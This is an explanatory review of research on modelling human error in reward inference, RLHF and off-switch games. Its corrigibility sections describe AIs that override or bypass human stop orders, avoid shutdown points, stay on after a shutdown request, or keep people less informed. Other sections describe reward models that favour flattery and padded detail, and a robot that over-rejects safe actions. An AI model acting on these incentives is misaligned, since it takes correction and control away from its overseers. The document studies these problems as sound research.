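A plausible misunderstanding produced a regret of 0.67 in another grid. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route had to end, so they considered only routes that ended there. The AI treated the goal as one source of reward among others, and inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that an AI should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. But the AI in the peanut example did assume too many, because it counted a packet the shopper never saw as one they had considered. Assuming too many options protects against the most extreme conclusions, but the AI can still mistake inattention for preference.

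### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether an AI with a nearly correct model will infer a nearly correct goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, even a small error in the AI's model of a person can lead it to badly misjudge that person's reward. For any set of observations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit, but the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

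The proof depends on a very peculiar person, though. Suppose the AI sees a driver turn the wheel by exactly 31.7 degrees. In the proof, people with one particular goal strongly prefer that exact angle. The preference covers such a narrow range of angles that it hardly affects their driving overall, but it makes a turn of exactly 31.7 degrees strong evidence that the driver has that goal. The AI doesn't know about the preference, so it infers a different goal. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the actions the AI observed.

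The encouraging result rules out such quirks by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. Then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Halving it halves the limit on the error in the inferred reward. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action depends on the reward. If people with different goals behave almost alike, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. The proof also assumes that a correct model would identify a single reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple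 navigation task in which the log-concavity condition fails.

They also derived a limit on the divergence for short-sighted people, but it can be very loose. For example, in a task with four actions and rewards of up to 1, if the AI assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is really 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of up to 720. A random guess among the four actions has a cross-entropy of only 1.39. The result therefore guarantees that a sufficiently accurate model will help, but it doesn't show that any actual model is accurate enough.

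In simulations with several biases, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the AI had to infer where the player wanted to land. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the recordings to serve as the true human policy, then changed the AI's model step by step from a near-optimal player to the clone. The inferred landing site became more accurate as they did so. But this was an easy test, because each step mixed more of the true policy into the model. A researcher who adds a new bias to a human model can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

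*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in its model of a person an AI can tolerate if it has unlimited data and must infer a reward with exactly the same best policies as the true one. If the AI assumes that people are optimal, it can tolerate no error. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will succeed with anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. This result doesn't cover the person who habitually takes route A, because they choose the worse route most often.

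The Boltzmann model is less robust to error if the AI must also rank the policies that aren't best, which it needs to do when the best one is unavailable. β is then the only part of the model that can be wrong without affecting the ranking. In a related model, where people maximise reward plus the randomness of their own actions, only the weight on that randomness can be wrong.

In simulations by Shah and colleagues, an AI that assumed optimality obtained only 8.5% of the available reward when the person was noisy but unbiased, while one that assumed Boltzmann rationality obtained 90.7%. But assuming optimality worked better when people were biased and not noisy, at 83 to 88% compared with 71 to 77%. Those people usually still reached the best location in the end, which was enough for the AI to find it. A model that allows for more kinds of error in theory can therefore do worse with a particular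 group of people.

Under either model, an AI can infer the wrong goals if it has a wrong belief about how people discount the future or how the world responds to their actions. Suppose a person discounts by 10% per step and can choose something worth 1 now or something worth 1.5 in five steps. The later reward is worth only 0.89 to them now, so they take the 1. An AI that thinks they discount by 1% per step will conclude that the later reward is worth at most 1.05 when it arrives. If the AI could then give them either that reward or something worth 1.2, both without delay, it would choose the wrong one. Skalse and Abate expect the harm to be small when the assumed discount rate is close to the true one, but their 2023 analysis did not cover approximate answers.

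*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can make the inferred reward almost the opposite of the true one. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person for whom A is better by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and a person for whom B is better by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the AI's conclusion about which option is better for the person.

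Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion partly because they measure the distance between rewards differently. They would count gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 as nearly the same, while Skalse and Abate ignore the size of the gap and count them as opposites. If the person is almost indifferent, mistaking A for B does them little harm. But a careless person with a lot at stake could behave the same way, and the mistake could harm them a lot.

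### Can behaviour alone separate goals from errors?

A designer who doesn't trust any particular human model might let the AI learn people's biases and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases:

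p(R) = π

The AI can observe only the person's policy π. For any reward, some planner would produce that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always do what the person does. So even an AI that could predict the person perfectly in every situation could not rule out any reward. Whatever it did on the person's behalf, its regret under some possible reward would be at least half of the worst possible regret.

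Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Armstrong lists three in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*: people are always fully rational, are always fully anti-rational, or have no preferences at all. On these accounts, the person on route A wants to take exactly that route, wants to avoid it and fails every day, or doesn't care. A programmer with a complete description of the person's behaviour could turn it into any of these explanations by adding a few lines, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than these.

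Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept is more complex than these, because it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate and why it sways them less for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so a complicated account of goals and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it.

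Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible. The two versions predict the same behaviour and are almost equally simple, so an AI can't tell which to believe by favouring simplicity, and if it acted on the reversed one it would do as much harm as it could.

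The AI therefore needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share some of these assumptions. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a simple assumption can be enough to pick out a complicated reward. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, he guesses that an AI probably needs only a few of these assumptions, though perhaps more than some optimists think.

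Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions on 12 kinds of simulated people, half of them with Boltzmann noise, in grid worlds. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave like that person. In one version, they gave the AI the true rewards for 7,000 tasks and had it infer the rewards for 1,000 others. In another, they gave it no rewards, but started the network as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted it to the person. The table shows how much of the available reward the AI obtained when it acted on the rewards it had inferred.

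| What the AI assumed | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| It knows people's rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| People are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Nothing about rewards or rationality | 2.6% |

We would expect the result in the last row from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Yet the same network was the best at predicting people's actions when the rewards stayed the same but the walls moved. Its accuracy for optimal people was 72%, compared with 64% for the version that assumed people were close to optimal.

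Learning a person's biases also introduced errors, because the neural networks of 2019 planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an AI with an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the reward, while the AI that learned the biases and knew some rewards obtained 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but expected it to shrink as networks improved.

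An AI may remain uncertain about a person's goal even if it models their bias correctly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines people who discount the near future especially steeply, as many experiments suggest people do. Even with unlimited data and the right model, an AI cannot generally work out what the same person ought to do if they discounted differently. This matters for an assistant meant to help someone stick to their long-term plans.

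### Noisy rationality in chatbot training

Developers of language models use reward inference on a very large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers and choose the better one. As *RIVAL* (2025) describes, developers train a reward model to predict these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual human model is one that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952:

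P(rater prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, where β is 1 and r is the reward of each answer. If 73% of raters prefer an answer, the formula puts its reward 1 point above the other's, and if 88% prefer it, the gap is 2 points. Freedman and colleagues note that the options in a comparison are the two things the person compares, so the AI is less likely to make the peanut mistake. But the formula still treats disagreement between raters as random noise around a single reward.

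*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how raters' preferences can be circular, for instance when accuracy decides one comparison and style another. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison.

Raters also differ in what they want. If half of them always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, their combined choices split 50/50, as they would if nobody cared about length, and a reward model trained on those choices will be indifferent to length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to find a reward that leads to the same behaviour. Comparisons of two answers don't meet an analogous standard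 for a mixed group of raters, because even with unlimited data developers couldn't tell which types of rater the group contains. They would need rankings of three or more answers to find out.

A bias that many raters share causes a different problem, because it does not average out. Suppose two answers are equally good, 80% of raters choose between them at random, and 20% always choose the more flattering one. The flattering answer then wins 60% of the time, and the formula gives it a reward 0.41 points higher. Hiring more raters would only make this estimate more precise, just as watching for more days made the AI surer about route A. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters who are in distress while they work, and concludes that their bias can survive in the reward model and affect the trained language model's answers. The paper's numbers are illustrative,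 and it does not measure how large the bias is among real raters.

The formula also accounts for which answer won but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if the winning answers in the data tend to be polite and detailed, a reward model may learn to favour politeness and detail even where they are irrelevant. The language model can then raise its score by adding detail that the user doesn't need.

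Even small departures from the formula can slow learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines how many comparisons are needed to learn from randomly chosen pairs of n answers. The number grows in proportion to n log n if raters follow the formula exactly, but roughly in proportion to n² if they depart from it by any fixed amount. For 1,000 answers, n² is about 145 times as large as n log n, though the actual ratio of comparisons needed also depends on other factors. The paper estimates that a typical level of agreement between raters corresponds to a departure of about 8 percentage points, which is well into the slower range. It does not conclude that RLHF is useless under these conditions, and RLHF clearly produces helpful chatbots.

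The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), which studied a language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot pushes an object. A judge saw two possible outcomes and chose the one closer to what had happened. Before training, the model's estimates of the probability of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points. Training on these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that could not occur.

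For example, suppose an object always ends up on the left or the right, each half the time. If the judge compares "middle" with "right", "middle" is closer whenever the object went left, so the judge picks it half the time. The other two pairs, "middle" with "left" and "left" with "right", also split evenly. The formula therefore gives all three outcomes the same probability, and the probability of "middle" rises from 0 to 33%.

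In the experiment, the distorted predictions exaggerated hazards. A robot that kept its old safety threshold therefore rejected safe actions, which reduced its utility per decision by about 3 percentage points in conditions it had trained on and 1 to 2 points in new ones. A training method that accounted for the judge's actual rule learned from the same comparisons without the distortion, so the comparisons were not the cause. The researchers knew this rule, but developers who train a chatbot on human ratings have to guess how their raters decide.

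## How does the assumed rate of human error affect whether an AI accepts correction?

An AI that has learned the wrong goal may do little harm if people can stop it. Whether it lets them can depend on its model of human behavior, because an AI that tries to do what a person wants has a reason to ignore a "stop" command that it believes is a mistake. In the simplest theory, an AI that expects its action to help accepts correction only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI is.

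### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI that is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U. The AI doesn't, but wants the outcome to be as good for the person as possible. It has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it (worth U) or switches the AI off (worth 0).

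Acting at once stands for any way of avoiding human control, such as disabling the off switch.

A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either 0 or the average of U. If the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly the best option.

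*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant estimates that an expensive hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to its user, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the AI asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

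The AI gains from asking only because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If lightning switched the AI off at random, waiting to see whether it struck would never be worth more than the better of the other two options.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. The AI's options are then worth:

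acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring beats acting only if e is below 1 − p, the AI's probability that the action is harmful. It beats switching off if e is below p. The table shows the case where the AI is 90% sure the action is good.

| Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 9 | defer |
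| 5% | 8 | 8.5 | defer |
| 10% | 8 | 8 | indifferent |
| 20% | 8 | 7 | act alone |

The threshold follows from Bayes' rule. If the AI assumes a human error rate of 5%, a "stop" would lower its belief that the action is good from 90% to 32%. If it assumes 20%, its belief would fall only to 69%, so it would still think the person was probably wrong.

A more confident AI tolerates fewer mistakes. At 99% confidence, it tolerates a human error rate of up to 1%, and an AI that is certain won't defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a similar result for an AI that learns preferences from a person's noisy choices. In the paper's simulations, an AI that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred. The paper assumes that the AI knows how noisy the person's choices are, so it does not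 test what happens when the AI is wrong about this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person's mistakes with noisy rationality:

P(person allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·U))

(The paper's own β decreases as rationality increases, with 0 for a perfectly rational person.) In the simple case, β = 0.2 gives an error rate of 12%, so an AI that is 90% sure acts alone. If the stakes double to +20 and −20, the error rate falls to 1.8% and the AI defers.

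They also worked out the incentive to defer when the AI's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

value of deferring − value of the best alternative = σ² × S − |μ| × P(person overrules the AI)

S is how much the person's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, when U rises by one unit. The AI therefore has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on U.

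Noisy rationality implies that people rarely miss a serious harm, but this is true only if they can see it. In Zhu and colleagues' laboratory games, people chose less reliably when payoffs were hard to compare, even if the loss was the same. An AI that proposes a long, complicated plan could therefore rely on people to veto it if it is harmful, when they are unlikely to do so.

### If the AI misjudges the error rate

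Suppose the person is wrong 5% of the time, but the AI assumes 20%. The AI therefore acts without deferring to the person and scores 8 on average, instead of the 8.5 it would have scored by deferring. Harmful actions go ahead 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% if it had deferred.

Suppose the person is wrong 20% of the time, but the AI assumes 5%. The AI defers and earns 7, when it would have earned 8 by acting without deferring. The person blocks a good action 18% of the time and allows a harmful one 2% of the time.

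Underestimating human error loses more value than overestimating it in this example, but only because the AI's 90% confidence is justified. If only 60% of its proposals are good, acting alone is worth 2, while deferring to someone who is wrong 20% of the time is worth 4. If the AI underestimates human error, the person can still catch its other mistakes. If it overestimates human error, it loses that check and stops seeing the decisions that could show it was wrong about the person.

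Designers could give an AI a stronger incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive but reduced the value the AI produced. The loss was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from.

### Wrongful stops and missed harms

A single error rate hides the difference between stopping a good action and allowing a harmful one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. In their model, acting beats deferring if

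P(good) × P(stopped if good) × average gain > P(harmful) × P(stopped if harmful) × average loss

The left side is what the person's wrongful stops cost, and the right side is what the justified ones save.

One uncomfortable consequence is that the AI can accept oversight from a person who hardly ever objects and avoid it from one who would stop every harmful action. Suppose the AI is 90% sure its action is good, and the action is worth +10 if good and −10 if harmful. If a cautious person stops every harmful action but also 20% of good ones, wrongful stops lose 1.8 in expected value and justified stops save 1, so the AI acts alone. If a permissive person allows every good action and stops only 10% of harmful ones, oversight loses nothing and saves 0.1, so the AI defers.

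*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that guarantee an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should. One is that the person never requests a shutdown that isn't needed.

The threshold can also be much lower than 10% for an AI that is 90% sure. In another version of the hotel example, Neth supposes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the AI does better by booking without asking. The threshold is so low because refusing a good booking loses 45 on average, while accepting a bad one loses only 5. Larger harms raise the threshold. In the simple case, if the harmful outcome were −30 instead of −10, the AI would defer even to someone who was wrong 20% of the time.

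Neth's broader objection is that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, but once people can send misleading signals, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about those values, which may be just as hard to get right. The AI may still be willing to listen without deferring. With a 2% error rate, it loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

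### When should an AI obey an order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that infers what a person wants from a series of orders, which it can disobey. The paper proves that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, an AI with a correct model can do better by learning from all the orders and overruling the bad ones, and it eventually obeys only the orders that are best for the person. Less rational people have more to gain from such an AI, but the AI takes longer to learn what they want.

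A wrong β can change what this AI does, because β determines how much weight it gives to orders compared with its initial beliefs. Milli and colleagues found that maximum likelihood avoids this problem. This method ignores initial beliefs and picks the preferences that make the orders most probable. In their model, a wrong β multiplies all the inferred preferences by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

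In the simple case, an AI using maximum likelihood would obey a "stop" at any error rate below 50%, however confident it had been. At a 20% error rate, this loses 1 point on average if the AI's confidence was justified, but protects the person if it was misplaced.

Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. Suppose a car's model of its passenger includes only time and cost. One road is quick and cheap, another is slow and expensive, and a scenic road is exactly halfway between them on both. No weighting of time and cost makes the scenic road the single best choice, so the car treats an order to take it as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, AIs whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. AIs whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than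 necessary but still learned to improve on the person's orders.

One suggested check is for the AI to obey the first several orders (ten in the simulations) and test whether its model could explain each one on its own. If the model often couldn't, the AI obeys from then on.

These results assume that people's errors are random. If a person took route A out of habit and an AI took this for a preference, the AI would treat a later request for route B as a mistake.

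### Errors elsewhere in the model

An AI can also refuse correction when it thinks the person is almost always right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the bad outcome at +54. The AI assumes the person errs less than 1% of the time. With this error, the AI thinks the risky action is best in either case, so it can explain a shutdown order only as one of the person's rare mistakes.

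In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the risky action is harmful. Each of these cases loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up for. If the programmers force the AI to shut down when told, the person can average 0.9 by always ordering the safe action and shutting the AI down if it takes the risky one instead. However, if the faulty AI can avoid the place where the person can tell it to shut down, it does.

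Carey also shows that the check proposed by Milli and colleagues can fail. If an AI can't tell a good action from a bad one, it will predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the check, and then take the bad action.

Even an AI with a correct model of human error may refuse to shut down if the game continues. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. If the AI proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down, the AI does better by staying on and proposing the other action. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this particular problem, because "shut down" then means that no other action is worth trying.

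### What if the person misunderstands the AI?

In the original game, a level-k person knows what the action is worth, so everyone above level 0 makes the right decision whatever they believe about the AI. A level-0 person who chose at random would be wrong half the time. The laboratory estimate that a third of people are at level 0 shouldn't be used to calculate the overall error rate, because people who ignore another player in a strategic game may still recognise an action that harms them. Using it would give an error rate of about 17%, high enough that an AI 90% sure its action is good would act alone.

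Beliefs about the AI matter when it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

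| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and accept on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The pair then earns 1 on average, compared with 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an AI can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. The AI could always defer without loss if it could first tell the person everything it had seen, but Garber and colleagues found that a limited ability to send messages can make an AI defer less.

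The AI's decision to ask can itself be informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a similar game. If the AI asks only in the dangerous case, its question reveals the danger and the person can respond correctly, but the question reveals nothing if the AI asks in every case.

To benefit from this, a person has to think about why the AI is asking. Garber and colleagues also studied people who don't, and compared them to level-1 players. In the file example, these people make the same decisions as before. But suppose running modern code on version 1.0 loses only 2 points instead of 5. A level-1 person with version 1.0 now expects the code to be worth 0.5 points on average, so they accept, as they do with version 2.0. The pair earns 1.25 points, the same as if the AI never asked. A person who realised that the AI asks only about modern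 code would refuse on version 1.0, and the pair would earn 1.75.

If asking had even a slight downside, an AI that knew it was dealing with a level-1 person would stop asking. A model with a single error rate would classify this person as unreliable, though their only mistake is to overlook what the question implies. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving a level-1 person more information can make the outcome worse, so an AI could have an incentive to keep them less informed. They left higher levels of reasoning to future work. No one appears to have studied those levels since, or what happens when an AI assumes the wrong level.

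### Should deference depend on human competence?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether these AIs should sometimes overrule people. One reply is that whether an AI accepts correction should not depend on its opinion of the person correcting it. People most need an off switch when the AI has a fault, and the same fault may have distorted that opinion. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

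*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a strict ranking of an AI's goals, with deference first, then keeping the off switch usable, being truthful, limiting side effects, and finally the task itself. Under this ranking, no amount of success at the task can justify disobedience. In the simple case, such an AI would defer regardless of how often the person makes mistakes.

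Deferring can lead to worse results. If the person decides at random, an AI that is right 90% of the time earns 4 points by deferring and 8 by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* adds that a household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be practically useless. It favors a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. But the faulty AI in Carey's example is poorly calibrated, because it is confident and wrong.

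Part of this disagreement comes from the off-switch game, in which acting without asking and disabling the off switch are the same move. In practice, a robot can pick up a mug without permission and still stop when told to. Designers could let the estimated error rate determine how often an AI asks, but not whether it obeys an order to stop. They would still have to decide in advance who may give that order. Otherwise, a toddler could stop a self-driving car on a motorway.

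## Can an AI estimate how rational a particular person is?

In the off-switch game, whether an AI should defer to a person depends on how often that person makes mistakes, and the designer has to assume an error rate in advance. The AI could instead treat the person's β or level as unknown and estimate it from what they do. This is simple if the AI already knows what the person wants. Otherwise, it can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they are careless or don't much mind which option they get.

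### A few choices with a known goal

Suppose a cook wants to deliver soup, and the AI knows this. The cook keeps choosing between a short route and a long one that is worth 1 point less. The AI thinks the cook is equally likely to be careless, with β = 0.5, or careful, with β = 3. After each choice it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(choice | β, known goal)

| Route taken | Probability if careless | Probability if careful | Belief that the cook is careful |
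|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | – | – | 50% |
| short | 62% | 95% | 60% |
| short | 62% | 95% | 70% |
| long | 38% | 5% | 23% |
| short | 62% | 95% | 31% |

It takes almost five short routes to make up for one long one, because a careful cook hardly ever takes the long route.

In *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011) did the same calculation for every possible β at once. In their example, someone chooses among actions worth 0, 2 and 10, and the observer's initial estimate of β averages 10. If the person picks the best action three times, the average rises only to 10.25, and after 30 such choices it is 10.53. If they instead pick each action once, the average falls to 0.107.

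An AI can therefore discover quickly that someone is careless, but it learns little from easy choices about how careful a careful person is, so it needs close ones. When two options are only 0.1 points apart, a person with a β of 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with a β of 20 picks it 88% of the time.

If a person repeatedly faces the same choice, the AI can estimate how rational they are from just the number of choices it has seen and the total value of the actions chosen. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz showed that no fixed-length summary is enough when the values can vary continuously. They also derived an update for an observer who doesn't know the person's payoffs or beliefs, but described it as quite difficult to compute in realistic cases.

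### Careless, or just not bothered?

An AI that doesn't know the person's goal faces another obstacle besides limited computing power. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that multiplying every reward in the Boltzmann formula by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves all predictions unchanged.

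Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. She may have a β of 1 and value tea 1 point more than coffee, or a β of 0.5 and value it 2 points more, or a β of 0.1 and value it 10 points more. Watching her for a year would not help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

This matters when the AI has to weigh Ann's preference against something else. If it only has to make her a drink, tea is the better choice in every case. But suppose Ben chooses coffee 88% of the time, and there is only one pot. If both have a β of 1, Ben's preference is worth 2 points and Ann's is worth 1, so the AI should make coffee. If Ann's β is 0.25 and Ben's is still 1, her preference is worth 4 points, and the AI should make tea.

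The AI needs information or assumptions from outside the observed choices to settle the question. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the reward, which lets them compare the β values for different possible goals. But fixing the size is a convention and doesn't show how much anyone cares about a goal.

Another option is to add something with a known value, such as money, to the choices. If Ann is as likely to choose tea as coffee plus 50 cents, then tea is worth 50 cents more to her than coffee, whatever her β. The AI can then work out her β from how often she chooses tea over coffee when no money is involved. It still can't compare her with Ben unless it assumes that 50 cents is worth the same to both of them.

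### Measuring β on a practice task

A third option is to give people a practice task with a known reward, measure their β there, and assume it stays the same when they pursue their own goals. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated people in grid worlds. The AI learned from demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or people stopping the robot partway. It first fitted a separate β for each type of feedback, using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. Then it had to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

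When the feedback was very noisy, this AI did about as well as one that knew the true β, and much better than one that assumed a β of 1, a common default.

Assuming a β that was too high did more harm than assuming one that was too low. Suppose a person values A 2 points more than B but picks B by mistake. If the AI assumes a β of 1, it gives this choice a 12% probability under the true reward. If it assumes a β of 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake almost rules out the true reward. When the person makes no mistakes, a low β makes the AI less confident, but the true reward still fits the choices as well as any other.

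Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. This is good advice when the AI is learning a person's goals, but it can make the AI defer too little, because an AI that underestimates β is more likely to dismiss a "stop" as a mistake.

Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about chance events. The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on the practice task was a poor estimate for the real task.

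In a small study, seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and also answered easy comparisons. Using the fitted β improved what the AI learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the AI could choose which type of feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback from careful people, but comparisons were more informative from careless ones. An AI that wrongly assumes people demonstrate well will therefore request demonstrations when comparisons would teach it more.

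These results are also evidence against describing a person with a single β, because the same seven people were close to optimal when they expressed their goals in one way and much worse when they used another.

### When a low β means the model is wrong

An estimated β can be useful even if it doesn't measure how rational the person is. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a small drone that has to fly past someone walking across a room. In the drone's model, people tend to walk straight to their goal. If someone swerves to avoid spilt coffee that the drone doesn't know about, their behaviour looks irrational and the estimated β falls. The person is behaving sensibly, so Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" instead of rationality.

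The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities as the person moves. The model predicts that the person will stay close to the straight line when β is high, and its predictions spread out in all directions when β is low. The drone rejects any path with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision at any moment, so it keeps further away when β is low. It gradually gives older observations less weight, so its estimate of β can rise again once the person is past the spill.

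The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared the estimated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones performed about equally well.
- When people walked around the spill, the drone that estimated β usually stayed further away from them than the other two, and it also arrived sooner.
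- When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, all three kept a similar distance, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster.

Both fixed values were extreme, so the test doesn't show how much better the estimate is than a sensible fixed value in between. Because the walks were recordings, the walkers couldn't react to the drone.

In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried a faster version of the method with people who could react. Their robot estimates β and the person's goal together by simulating 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics card. In a speed test, it made about 125 predictions a second for one person. In a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, it made 11 a second for five people with 21 possible goals.

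At first the robot was too cautious, because its predictions for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers had to add a rule that someone standing still would not suddenly move fast. They attributed some near misses to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behavior. People often changed course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't allow for.

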